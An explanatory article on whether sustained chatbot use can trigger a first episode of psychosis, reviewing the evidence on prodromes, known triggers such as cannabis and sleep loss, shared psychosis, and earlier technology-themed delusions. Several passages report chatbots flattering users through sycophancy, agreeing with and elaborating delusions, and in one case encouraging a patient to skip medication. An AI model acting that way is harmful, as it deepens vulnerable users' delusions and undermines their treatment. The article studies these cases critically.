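# Can sustained chatbot use precipitate psychosis in people with no psychiatric history?

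## What is a first episode of psychosis, and what does having no psychiatric history rule out?

AI-associated psychosis, popularly called "AI psychosis", is psychosis that begins or worsens during heavy use of a chatbot, a program that uses a large language model to hold conversations. It is not a diagnosis in either of the manuals that psychiatrists use, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Since 2025, psychiatrists and journalists have described people who became delusional over weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot, some of whom had never received a psychiatric diagnosis. It is disputed whether the chatbot triggered these episodes or shaped an illness that was already developing, and the two can look alike to an observer.

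### Psychosis and the conditions that involve it

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. Its symptoms are delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thought, and any one of them is enough. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence and that their culture does not explain, such as a woman's certainty that newsreaders are sending her coded instructions. Trusting a horoscope is not a delusion, because many people in the same culture do it. A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room, and it seems as real as an ordinary perception. Disorganised thought shows in speech that slides from topic to topic until a listener cannot follow it.

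*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compared the published reports of chatbot cases with the symptom lists in the diagnostic manuals. Delusions were by far the most common feature, hallucinations were rare, and classical thought disorder was not prominent. Most of the reports came from journalists, who have reason to choose cases with vivid delusions over cases with muddled ones.

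A first episode of psychosis is the first time a person has a psychotic illness, whatever the later diagnosis. Several illnesses can produce psychosis. Schizophrenia lasts for months or years. Mania is a period of elevated or irritable mood, high energy and racing thoughts, usually with little need for sleep. Psychiatrists call it mania with psychotic features when it includes delusions or hallucinations. The delusions are often grandiose, such as the person's belief that they have a special mission or have solved physics. Brief psychotic disorder lasts at least a day and less than a month and ends in full recovery, so a psychiatrist can be sure of the diagnosis only afterwards.

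### Vulnerability, triggers and what keeps an episode going

Most research on why episodes begin starts from the vulnerability-stress model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring set out in 1977. Vulnerability is a person's lasting susceptibility to psychosis. It may come from genes, brain development, early trauma or habits of thought, and there may have been no earlier sign of it. An episode begins when stress passes the threshold of what the person can adapt to. This threshold is lower in more vulnerable people, and could range from the stress of moving house to something worse than living through a war. Later versions of the model add that long or repeated stress lowers the threshold.

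Finding a vulnerability in a patient does not rule out the chatbot as a trigger, because the stress-vulnerability model predicts one in nearly everyone who falls ill, whatever the trigger was.

Clinicians sort causes of psychosis by when they act. Suppose a student has an aunt with schizophrenia, stays awake for most of a week before an exam, becomes psychotic, and then smokes cannabis every day. The inherited risk predisposed the student, the lost sleep precipitated the episode, and the cannabis is prolonging it. A chatbot could precipitate an episode or prolong one. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, treat it as a new kind of stressor, available around the clock, which can reduce sleep and displace the people who would otherwise contradict the user. They offer this as a guide for research and make no causal claim.

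To precipitate an episode of psychosis is to cause it at a time when the person would not otherwise have had it. The claim that a chatbot did this compares two hypothetical versions of one person over the same months, with the same genes, stresses and drug use, only one of whom talks to the chatbot for hours a day. If only the heavy user becomes psychotic, the use precipitated the episode. This is true even if the other version would have fallen ill three years later, and a delay of that length matters a good deal to a twenty-year-old. If both fall ill in the same month, one believing that ChatGPT is a god and the other that the neighbours have bugged the flat, the chatbot influenced the content of the delusion but did not cause the onset of the illness. If the psychosis began before the heavy use, the chatbot can at most have worsened or prolonged it.

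Under this definition, chatbot use counts as a precipitant even if it acts indirectly. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, points out in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that people in the reported cases often stayed up all night and withdrew from company, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. If a chatbot kept a user awake for ten nights and the lack of sleep triggered psychosis, the chatbot use was a precipitant, even if the content of the replies played no part. The definition also depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. If the user would have spent those ten nights on a conspiracy forum instead, the chatbot made little difference to the onset.

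### Four meanings of "no history"

Accounts of chatbot cases often mention that the person had no history. The phrase can mean any of four things:

- no earlier psychosis;
- no earlier diagnosis of any mental disorder, which is what "no psychiatric history" ordinarily means;
- no family history, that is, no close relative with a psychotic illness;
- no detectable vulnerability, so that a careful examiner, looking before the episode, would have found nothing.

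Only the last of the four would show that a chatbot had caused psychosis in a person with no discernible liability to it.

An absence of earlier psychosis is true of every first episode by definition. It rules out a relapse and nothing else.

A clean psychiatric record is more informative, but it is also common among people whose psychosis has no connection with chatbots. In Parma, Italy, 285 of 489 first-episode patients (58.3%) had never been in contact with specialist mental health services, according to *Psychiatric antecedents in young patients with first episode psychosis*. The Swedish study *Prevalence and predictors of healthcare use for psychiatric disorders* followed 7,733 people who had a first episode between 2006 and 2013, before ChatGPT existed. Depending on how the patients later fared, between 37% and 55% of them had received no specialist care for another psychiatric disorder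 in the previous three years. Both figures overstate the share with no diagnosis at all, since a family doctor may have treated some of these patients for depression, and the Swedish count goes back only three years. Even so, a large minority of first-episode patients, and perhaps half, would be described as having "no psychiatric history", so the lack of a prior diagnosis in a reported case of AI-associated psychosis is not unusual.

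Family history is a weak guide too. Many people who develop psychosis have no affected parent or sibling. Families can be small, and relatives may have hidden an illness or never seen a doctor. Inherited risk is also spread over many genes, so two healthy parents can have a child whose inherited risk is higher than either of theirs.

The prodrome is the main reason a clean psychiatric record doesn't show that a person was well. It consists of weeks to years of milder changes that often precede a first episode, such as low mood, withdrawal, poor concentration and odd ideas the person still half doubts. People usually recognise it only in hindsight. Benrimoh, Dlugunovych and colleagues (2024), in *On the proportion of patients who experience a prodrome*, pooled 71 articles covering 13,774 patients and estimated that 78.3% had had one (95% confidence interval 72.8 to 83.2). Results varied widely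 between studies, and a new study's result would be expected to fall between 41% and 94%. Most studies relied on what patients remembered after the illness had begun, when people tend to recall earlier experiences as warning signs. Benrimoh and colleagues also could not tell whether the remaining fifth had no prodrome or had one that the questions missed.

Medical records written at the time don't depend on later recall. Inns, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, searched the notes of 1,545 first-episode patients in south London, where a specialist clinic looks for people at high risk of psychosis. The clinic had missed 92.3% of them. Of those it missed, 85.6% had at least one psychotic symptom in their notes, and the first such entry came on average 18 months before the study's cut-off, which was six months before the recorded onset. Mental health staff were already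 seeing these patients, but the symptoms did not lead to a referral that the clinic accepted. The sample covers only the 31.7% of patients whose notes went back far enough, and it cannot give a rate for people who had never seen a psychiatrist, because they had no notes to search.

A first mania can build up for as long as a first psychosis. In the hospital records analysed in *A transdiagnostic prodrome for severe mental disorders*, the median prodrome lasted 26 months before bipolar disorders and 24 months before psychotic disorders, though about 14% of the whole sample had no detectable early signs.

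Even full psychosis can go unrecorded for a while. *Prodromal symptoms and the duration of untreated psychosis* reports a median of 58 days between onset and treatment in adults, and 91 days in patients who fell ill at a younger age. If a man's chatbot use soars after onset but before he is treated, his records will make it look as if a healthy person began using a chatbot heavily and then became psychotic, although the psychosis came first.

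None of this shows that the illness would have developed anyway. Mild psychotic experiences, such as occasionally hearing a voice, affect about 5 to 7% of adults according to *Psychotic experiences in the general population, a review*, while schizophrenia and related disorders affect close to 1%, so most people with such experiences never develop one of these illnesses. Benrimoh and colleagues note that most people whom clinics have already classed as high-risk do not become psychotic either, even over ten years. An early symptom discovered afterwards is therefore compatible with a chatbot having triggered the episode. Treating the episode itself as proof of a hidden vulnerability would be circular, because no case could then count as one without it. Evidence can answer the question if the question is limited to people who had no diagnosis and no recognisable symptoms before their heavy use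 began.

### What is particular about a chatbot

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further to produce the kinds of replies that people rate highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate. Au Yeung and colleagues trace sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, to this stage of training. A sycophantic chatbot could reinforce a delusion by agreeing where a friend might disagree.

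Other features concern the user's relationship with the chatbot more than the content of the conversation. Many chatbots carry information about the user between conversations, so an idea raised in March can be treated as already agreed in May. Some speak aloud, and Au Yeung and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a system more when it had a generated voice and when it called itself "I". Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) observe in *Characterizing the spiral* that a human listener eventually gets tired or irritated and stops, whereas a chatbot can keep elaborating a worrying line of thought indefinitely.

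### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author, object

In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, software engineer Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux, who has lived experience of schizophrenia, and psychiatrist John Torous proposed that "AI psychosis" groups different things together and that cases should be sorted by what the chatbot did. Their abstract, on the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center website, lists four roles for the chatbot. The examples here are invented.

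- As a catalyst, the chatbot brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. An accountant who has always been well starts discussing her dreams with a chatbot, talks to it every night for a month, and becomes certain that it has chosen her to deliver a message. Without it she would have stayed well.
- As an amplifier, it worsens symptoms that already exist. A man with stable schizophrenia mentions an old suspicion about his neighbour, the chatbot agrees that the neighbour's behaviour is odd, and a thought he had learned to set aside takes hold again.
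- As a co-author, it helps to build a harmful story. A retired engineer suspects a pattern in number plates, and over several weeks the chatbot contributes a code, a secret organisation and a plan for confronting it.
- As an object, it is what the delusion is about. A student believes that a chatbot she has opened twice is reading her thoughts.

The catalyst and amplifier roles describe how the chatbot affected the course of the illness, while the co-author and object roles describe its place in the delusion's content. One case can involve both kinds of role, as with the accountant, whose chatbot is also the object of her delusion. A transcript can prove that a chatbot co-wrote a delusion, but that does not establish whether the chatbot was a catalyst.

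Most of the argument about people with no psychiatric history depends on the distinction between catalyst and amplifier, which is drawn inconsistently. In the abstract, "catalyst" applies only to previously healthy people. In the Harvard Gazette, Torous first requires only that the person had no earlier psychotic illness, which would include someone with ten years of depression, but later describes a person who was not likely to develop the illness at all. He limits "amplifier" to people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, while *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes an amplifier as reinforcing prodromal symptoms. For a young man six months into a prodrome that nobody has noticed, the chatbot could only be a catalyst under Torous's definition, but it would be an amplifier under the other. If roughly four in five first episodes follow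 a prodrome, the choice of definition determines how most of them are classified.

Torous thinks chatbots very rarely act as a catalyst for psychosis, because patients are not arriving at hospitals saying that AI caused their illness. An experienced clinician's impression deserves some weight, but patients seldom name the cause of their own psychosis, and a doctor who does not ask about chatbots may never learn that a patient used one.

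### The dispute over the name

In 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial titled *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* Augustin and colleagues summarise his argument as being that the exchanges feel real and the technology is obscure enough to leave room for paranoia. Østergaard was writing about people already prone to psychosis, but the names the press began using for cases in mid-2025, "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI psychosis", omit that qualification. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, wrote that the hypothesis now looked prescient. Østergaard was more reserved. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that he called for systematic studies in a field where anecdotes were multiplying and evidence was lacking.

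Au Yeung and colleagues collect the arguments for recognizing psychosis linked to chatbot use as a condition of its own. A named condition would prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use and give researchers shared criteria for identifying cases. It would also let regulators count harms as they count the side effects of drugs, and put pressure on developers. They also argue that the experience is new, because the machines in earlier patients' delusions did not answer, whereas a chatbot replies and helps develop the delusion. The nearest established idea is *folie à deux*, in which two people come to share one delusion.

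Against this, *AI psychosis is not a new threat* calls the phenomenon "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology", while accepting that a machine that replies makes collusion easier. Existing diagnoses, including mania and ICD-11's acute and transient psychotic disorder, can cover many of the cases, and a psychiatrist can record chatbot use as a contributing factor under any of them. Au Yeung and colleagues add that the label "AI psychosis" carries stigma, and that people already apply it to mania without psychosis and to emotional dependence. The label could also influence how people describe their experiences, as they learn its terms from the news or from a chatbot.

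Most of the practical benefits do not require a new diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that doctors take a "technological history" (which systems, how many hours, how late at night) whether or not the condition gains recognition. The proposed names also carry different assumptions. Augustin and colleagues prefer "AI-associated delusions", which they define as false beliefs that user and chatbot build together. This definition excludes someone who has barely used a chatbot. "AI-induced psychosis" carries the strongest assumption because it asserts a cause. DSM-5-TR uses "induced" for one group of psychoses, those brought on by substances or medication, but it requires that the substance be capable of producing the symptoms, and nobody has yet established that a chatbot can produce them.

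## What is known to trigger a first episode of psychosis?

Psychiatrists accept several triggers for a first episode of psychosis, but the quality of the evidence varies. The evidence is most complete for cannabis, whose role researchers have tested with laboratory experiments, population studies and genetics. For most other triggers, they have a statistical association and a plausible mechanism.

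Triggers also work at different speeds. A large dose of THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, can bring on psychotic symptoms within minutes, and several nights without sleep can do so within days. Childhood abuse raises the risk for decades but doesn't determine when an episode will happen. Cannabis can act in both ways. *Cannabis, cannabinoids and health* distinguishes acute psychosis, which can follow even a first large dose, from the long-term risk of a psychotic disorder, which is no higher in people who use the drug less than once a week.

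Heavy chatbot use could act quickly or slowly. A week of all-night conversations might act like a drug binge, while a year in which a chatbot replaced someone's friends would be closer to social isolation. An effect that appears within days can be tested on volunteers, but a slow one takes years of follow-up to detect.

### Cannabis

*Psychiatric symptoms caused by cannabis constituents* (Hindley, Beck and colleagues, 2020) combined 15 double-blind experiments in which healthy people took THC on one occasion and a placebo on another. Researchers rated their symptoms, usually between ten minutes and two hours after the dose. THC raised scores for delusions, hallucinations and related symptoms by 0.91 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.14), a large effect. This estimate is close to the maximum the experiments could have given, because Hindley and colleagues used the highest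 dose or the time when symptoms were worst whenever an experiment included more than one.

People differ in how strongly they react to THC. In *Descriptive Psychopathology of the Acute Effects of Intravenous Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol Administration in Humans* (Colizzi, Weltens and colleagues, 2019), 94% of 16 healthy volunteers injected with the drug had at least mild effects within 20 minutes. In *Delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol increases striatal glutamate levels in healthy individuals*, 11 volunteers (69%) were sensitive to the drug's psychosis-like effects and their scores rose by about 6 points on average, while the others' scores hardly changed. The same experiment points to a mechanism, because THC raised levels of glutamate, a signalling chemical, in the striatum, a deep part of the brain where dopamine signalling is thought to go wrong in psychosis.

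The experiments show that THC causes temporary psychotic symptoms, but not whether it causes a psychotic illness. Nobody could ethically give volunteers cannabis every day for years to find out, so that evidence has to come from observing people who chose to use it.

The risk of psychosis rises with how often people use cannabis. Robinson, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-thresholds for the association between frequency of cannabis use and the development of psychosis*, pooled ten studies with 7,390 participants. Compared with people who never used cannabis, yearly users had no extra risk and monthly users had little if any. Weekly users were 1.35 times as likely to develop psychosis (1.19 to 1.52), and daily users were 1.76 times as likely (1.47 to 2.12).

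Other estimates are higher. An earlier meta-analysis, which *The Maudsley environmental risk score for psychosis* draws on, put the odds of psychosis in the heaviest users at 3.9 times those of non-users (2.84 to 5.34), without adjusting for other differences between the groups. In the European case-control study EU-GEI, reported in *The contribution of cannabis use*, the odds for daily users varied with the strength of the cannabis. They were 4.8 times those of non-users for high-potency cannabis (2.5 to 6.3) and 2.2 times for weaker cannabis (1.4 to 3.6). If that link is entirely causal, removing high-potency cannabis would prevent about 12% of first episodes across the study's sites and 30% in London, according to *Non-Genetic Factors in Schizophrenia*.

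Most regular cannabis users never become psychotic. *Affective Instability and Regular Cannabis Use During Adolescence and Subsequent Risk* reports that, in a birth cohort, fewer than 5 of 69 regular adolescent users had a psychotic disorder at 24. Their adjusted odds were about three times those of non-users, but with so few cases the estimate is very imprecise (1.25 to 7.88).

A dose-response pattern could also come from reverse causation, in which the emerging illness causes the exposure. Someone in a prodrome might smoke cannabis to calm their nerves, and smoke more as their symptoms get worse. *The Behavioral Sequelae of Cannabis Use in Healthy People* describes cohort studies that bear on this. One followed 6,534 people from birth, and cannabis use at 15 or 16 predicted psychosis by 30 even after the researchers adjusted for early symptoms, tobacco, other drugs and psychosis in the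 parents. In another, cannabis use at 16 predicted psychotic symptoms at 19, but psychotic symptoms at 13 also predicted later cannabis use, so the effect probably runs in both directions.

Geneticists have also used a method called Mendelian randomisation to test whether heavy cannabis use leads to schizophrenia or the reverse. People receive their gene variants at conception, so a later illness cannot have altered them. If variants that incline people to heavy cannabis use also make schizophrenia more common, cannabis is probably a cause. The illness is probably leading to the cannabis use if variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia also make heavy use more common. The method can mislead when one variant affects both traits separately.

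Several early analyses found more support for schizophrenia leading to cannabis use than for the reverse, but their genetic data on cannabis were weak. *Cross-ancestry genetic investigation of schizophrenia, cannabis use disorder, and tobacco smoking* (Johnson, Austin-Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) used much larger samples and a technique that allows for genetic variants with separate effects on both traits. It found evidence of causation in both directions, as well as shared genes. *The genetic relationship between cannabis use disorder, cannabis use and psychiatric disorders* (Galimberti, Overstreet and colleagues, 2025) found two-way links between cannabis use disorder (problematic use) and most of the psychiatric disorders tested, but not the same pattern for cannabis use in general.

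EU-GEI's data count against the idea that cannabis is linked to psychosis simply because people with a high inherited risk of schizophrenia are more drawn to the drug. In *The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use*, a score combining many genetic variants related to schizophrenia did not predict whether participants used cannabis or how often, and the link between cannabis and psychosis remained after adjustment for the score. Such scores measure inherited risk only partly, so that risk may still explain some of the link.

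*Relationships between cannabis use and mental disorders* (2026), a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, weighed all these kinds of evidence and concluded that daily cannabis use is a contributory cause of psychosis. The size of the effect is less certain. Many cannabis users also smoke tobacco, and in one cohort the link disappeared after adjustment for tobacco and other factors. Bramness (2026) notes in *Cannabis and psychosis* that most acute cannabis-induced episodes resolve within days and that researchers still debate whether the drug can cause a persistent psychosis.

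Cannabis may also cause psychosis to start earlier in people who would have developed it anyway. HealthDay (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 149 studies in which users fell ill an average of 2.5 years earlier than non-users, with no difference among people under 20. Some of the gap could arise because cannabis users tend to be young.

### Stimulants

Amphetamines and cocaine release dopamine or prolong its action, and the psychosis they cause can closely resemble schizophrenia. In small experiments around 1970, researchers gave repeated doses of amphetamine to volunteers who had used it before, and most became paranoid within days.

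The most informative study of illicit use, *Dose-Related Psychotic Symptoms in Chronic Methamphetamine Users* (McKetin et al., 2013), followed 278 dependent users who had never had schizophrenia or mania. The odds of psychotic symptoms were 5.3 times as high in months when a person used the drug as in months when the same person didn't (95% CI 3.4 to 8.3), and about 11 times as high in months with 16 or more days of use. Genes and childhood can't explain the difference because they don't change from month to month, but lost sleep could explain part of it.

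Prescribed stimulants carry a much smaller absolute risk. In *Psychosis with Methylphenidate or Amphetamine in Patients with ADHD*, Moran and colleagues (2019) studied 221,846 American teenagers and young adults starting treatment. About 1 in 660 developed psychosis, and the rate was 1.65 times as high on amphetamine as on methylphenidate (1.31 to 2.09). The study had no untreated group, so it cannot show how much risk either drug adds. In a later case-control study of hospital patients, Moran and colleagues (2024) found that people who had taken prescribed amphetamine in the past month had 2.68 times the odds of a first psychosis or mania (1.90 to 3.77), and about five times the odds at large doses.

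In an individual patient, drug use shortly before an episode is weak evidence that the drug caused it. Doctors check whether the psychosis fades with abstinence, as a drug-induced psychosis should. *Substance-Induced Psychoses* warns that this test is imperfect, since some patients keep hallucinating long after they stop taking the drug.

### Sleep loss

Experiments on sleep loss provide unusually direct evidence. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis With Increasing Time Awake* (Waters et al., 2018) reviewed 21 studies with a total of 760 people who stayed awake for long periods. Distorted perception and irritability appeared within one or two days, complex hallucinations after two to four days, and delusions after three. Normal sleep ended the symptoms in many but not all cases.

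Few people stay awake for three days, but milder sleep loss also has an effect. In *Disrupting Sleep* (2018), Reeve and colleagues limited 68 volunteers to four hours of sleep a night for three nights. Paranoia, hallucinations and muddled thinking increased compared with a normal week, but grandiose ideas did not. The increases were mainly due to the volunteers' worse mood.

In *The effects of improving sleep on mental health*, Freeman and colleagues (2017) tested whether treating insomnia reduces paranoia and hallucinations. They randomly assigned 3,755 British students with insomnia to online sleep therapy or to no extra treatment. The therapy greatly improved their sleep and slightly reduced both paranoia and hallucinations.

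These findings all concern symptoms, most of them mild. It is much less clear how often sleep loss precipitates a first episode, because sleeplessness is also an early sign of psychosis and especially of mania. If a man has not slept for four nights, the lack of sleep may be causing mania or resulting from it, and each can make the other worse.

Triggers also often occur together. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept for about five hours over six nights while talking intensively to ChatGPT. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. With so much sleep loss and drug use, the case can hardly show whether the chatbot contributed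 to the onset.

### Stressful events and bereavement

*Life Events and Psychosis* (Beards et al., 2013) pooled 13 studies of adults and found that the odds of psychotic disorder or psychotic experiences were 3.2 times as high in people who had been through stressful events (95% CI 2.15 to 4.75). The usual explanation is that stress hormones make the dopamine system more reactive. Most of the studies were small and relied on memory, and people who have just been ill may recall more stressful events because they search their past for a cause. An emerging illness can also lead someone to lose a job or a relationship, and the loss can then be mistaken for the trigger.

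A death in the family is better evidence of a trigger because the patient's illness rarely causes it. In an American survey, Keyes and colleagues (2014) found that first manic episodes were more common after the unexpected death of a loved one, mainly in later adulthood. Hallucinations alone are a poor sign of illness in bereaved people. The Welsh doctor Dewi Rees interviewed 293 widowed people for a study published in 1971, and nearly half had sensed, seen or heard their dead husband or wife.

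Childhood adversity acts more slowly. The meta-analysis of 36 studies used in *The Maudsley environmental risk score for psychosis* found that the odds of psychosis were 2.78 times as high (2.34 to 3.31) in people who had been through abuse, parental separation or similar experiences as in people who had not.

### Isolation and migration

Bourque and colleagues (2011) pooled studies of how often migrants and their children develop psychotic disorders. The rate was 2.3 times that of the native population in migrants (2.0 to 2.7) and 2.1 times in their children (1.8 to 2.5). Because the children had not migrated, the strain of migrating cannot fully explain the higher rates. Most researchers instead propose discrimination and life as an outsider as explanations.

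Loneliness is harder to interpret. Michalska da Rocha and colleagues (2018) pooled 13 studies and found a moderate correlation of 0.32 (0.20 to 0.44) between loneliness and psychotic symptoms, mostly from surveys that measured both at the same time. Loneliness could contribute to psychosis because isolated people have nobody to tell them that an idea is strange. But withdrawal is one of the most common features of a prodrome, so the illness could equally be causing the loneliness.

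### Childbirth

Childbirth is the clearest natural trigger because its date is known and an emerging psychosis cannot have caused it. Kendell and colleagues (1987) found that women in Edinburgh were about 22 times as likely to be admitted to hospital with psychosis in the month after giving birth as in an average month before pregnancy.

Postpartum psychosis also occurs in women with no obvious psychiatric history. Valdimarsdóttir and colleagues (2009), in *Psychotic Illness in First-Time Mothers with No Previous Psychiatric Hospitalizations*, searched Swedish records of nearly 750,000 first births. Within 90 days of giving birth, 892 mothers (1.2 per thousand) were hospitalized with psychosis, and 436 of them had never been psychiatric inpatients. Some of the 436 may have been treated for milder illnesses without being admitted. The leading explanations are the abrupt fall in hormones, changes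 in the immune system and broken sleep. Many of the women turn out to be prone to bipolar disorder.

### How often a brief or drug-induced psychosis lasts

Most people who have a triggered psychosis do not later develop schizophrenia, although a substantial minority do. This suggests that triggers do more than expose an illness that was about to begin anyway, since most people would then develop a lasting disorder.

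Murrie, Lappin and colleagues (2020), in *Transition of substance-induced, brief, and atypical psychoses to schizophrenia*, pooled 50 studies with more than 40,000 patients. Doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia in 25% of people with a substance-induced psychosis and 36% of those whose first psychosis was brief, atypical or unspecified, according to a summary in Psychiatric News (2019). Among substance-induced psychoses, the rate was 34% after cannabis and 10% after alcohol, according to *Cannabis, psychosis, and violence*. For psychedelics, *Reconsidering evidence for psychedelic-induced psychosis* reports a rate of 13.1% (9.4 to 17.9) over about ten years.

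The cannabis figure was probably too high. Javed and Reagu (2026) point out that three of the six studies behind it used the same Danish register over overlapping years, so some patients were counted more than once. After removing the duplicates and adding newer studies, they and their colleagues estimate that 20% (14 to 28) of patients later receive a diagnosis in the schizophrenia group and 5% a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Individual studies ranged from 0 to 37%. Studies based on national or regional registers gave higher figures than those based on one hospital, probably because a single hospital's records miss patients who fall ill again elsewhere. *The transition from cannabis induced psychosis to primary psychosis* (Rognli, 2025) reports a rate of 36% within six years (31.4 to 41.0), based on Norway's national register.

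For some patients, then, the drug-induced episode was an early stage of a lasting illness, whether or not the drug helped to cause it. The rest did not develop schizophrenia during follow-up, as one would expect if triggers can produce psychosis in people who were not about to develop a lasting disorder. These studies were not limited to people with no psychiatric history, so the rates may differ in that group. Among Danish patients who went on to develop schizophrenia, half were diagnosed within 3.1 years. Most reports of AI-associated psychosis date from 2025 or later, so it is too early to know how many of those patients will have a lasting illness.

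### Shared psychosis

The closest human precedent for a delusion that develops in conversation is *folie à deux*, or shared psychosis, which the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described in 1877. In the classic account, a person with a delusion lives closely with someone else, and the two are cut off from other people. The second person hears the belief every day, has nobody else to check it with, and comes to share it and add to it.

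*The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) reviewed 42 pairs of people with shared delusions, from reports published between 1993 and 2005. All but one of the pairs were close family, and about half were couples. The reports described social isolation in 64% of cases, compared with 84% in an earlier review covering 1942 to 1993. Exposure to the first person's psychosis lasted six years on average, but this figure is doubtful because the same review gives a shorter average for the length of the relationships. In nearly every pair, the second person's delusions were as intense as the first's.

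Of the 42 people who fell ill second, only 5 (12%) had a reported psychiatric history and 12 (29%) had a reported family history, though the case reports may have left some histories out. Doctors also diagnosed another condition in 12 of the 42, including schizophrenia in six. Arnone and colleagues therefore suggest that the second person may have become ill anyway, and that the first person's influence may only affect when it happens.

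Their evidence does not establish the last part. A liability to psychosis does not rule out a trigger, and without a comparison group of people who lived with a deluded relative and stayed well, the evidence cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Shared genes are a poor explanation for the cases in couples, who are not blood relatives, although people with similar liabilities may choose each other as partners.

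The review does not establish whether separating the pair cures the second person, as psychiatrists traditionally taught. If separation reliably worked, that would be good evidence that the relationship was maintaining the delusion. Doctors used separation alone for only 8 of the 42 second people, many received medication, and the review does not report how many recovered after each treatment. Earlier work by the same group found that separation does not always end the symptoms. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) describes a mother and daughter who had lived in near-total isolation for ten years. Treated with medication on separate wards, the mother recovered fully and the daughter partly.

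Doctors have already applied this approach to chatbot use, with the same difficulty in interpreting the result. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis whose chatbot had encouraged him to skip his medication. His team helped him cut back his use and moved his support to an in-person group. His delusions weakened over three months, but he had also started antipsychotic injections, which alone could explain the improvement.

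Shared psychosis is also an imperfect comparison for chatbot use because the delusion starts with a person who is already ill. A chatbot has no illness, and in many of the reported cases the idea began with the user.

### How the evidence compares

Epidemiologists often judge possible causes against nine criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. In *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?*, Pourebrahim, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) applied these criteria to cannabis and concluded that five support a causal role. Their pooled odds ratio of 2.88 (2.24 to 3.70) deserves less weight, because it combines studies with very different designs.

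The table uses four of the criteria: timing (whether the exposure clearly comes first), dose-response (whether more exposure brings more risk), experiment (whether giving or removing the exposure changes symptoms) and plausibility (whether there is a credible mechanism). The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Trigger | Timing | Dose-response | Experiment | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
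| Cannabis, single large dose | Strong: minutes to hours | Moderate: most experiments tested one dose | Strong, for brief symptoms | Strong |
| Cannabis, frequent use over years | Moderate: early symptoms also predict use | Strong | Weak: no experiment on lasting illness | Strong |
| Stimulants | Strong: hours to days | Strong | Moderate: small, old experiments | Strong |
| Sleep loss | Moderate: clear in the laboratory, but also an early sign of illness | Strong: symptoms grow with time awake | Strong, for symptoms | Strong |
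| Stressful events and bereavement | Moderate: clearest for deaths | Weak | None | Moderate |
| Isolation and migration | Weak for isolation, moderate for migration | Weak | None | Moderate |
| Childbirth | Strong: days to weeks | Does not apply | None | Strong |
| Shared psychosis | Moderate: the first person is usually ill beforehand | Weak | Weak: doctors usually combine separation with drugs | Moderate |

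## Did earlier technologies cause delusions, or only supply their content?

People have had delusions about machines for more than two centuries, but no machine is an established trigger of psychosis. If radio, television and the internet changed only what patients' delusions were about, that is some reason to expect the same of chatbots. The strength of that reason depends on whether anyone checked if the earlier technologies also caused delusions, and on how similar chatbots are to them.

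### The Air Loom and the influencing machine

In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary at London's Bethlem Hospital, published a book about a patient named James Tilly Matthews. Matthews, a former tea merchant, believed that a gang was controlling his mind and body with an "Air Loom", a machine that ran on magnetically charged gases. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, count Haslam's book among the earliest detailed accounts of a delusion about technology. Matthews's idea of the machine combined the chemistry of gases with "animal magnetism", both fashionable in the late eighteenth century. No Air Loom existed, so exposure to one cannot have made him ill.

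In 1919, the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who attributed their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations to what he called an "influencing machine". They drew on the most advanced technology of the day to describe it, but could not explain how it worked. Tausk interpreted the machine as a projection of the patient's own body. He also thought it usually appeared late in the illness, when patients who had already noticed strange changes in themselves looked for a cause.

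### Shaping an illness and producing one

Psychiatrists call an influence pathoplastic if it shapes the form an illness takes, including what the delusions are about, and pathogenic if it helps produce the illness. The German psychiatrist Karl Birnbaum drew this distinction around 1920. A precipitant is pathogenic in this sense.

An exposure can cause a delusion, supply its content, or do both. Cannabis can trigger a psychosis in which a man believes the police are following him, and the delusion need not involve the drug. Radio can supply the content of a delusion in a woman who would have fallen ill at the same time without it. Bombardment can do both, as when a soldier becomes psychotic under fire and hears voices in the shells. A delusion about a machine is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the machine caused it.

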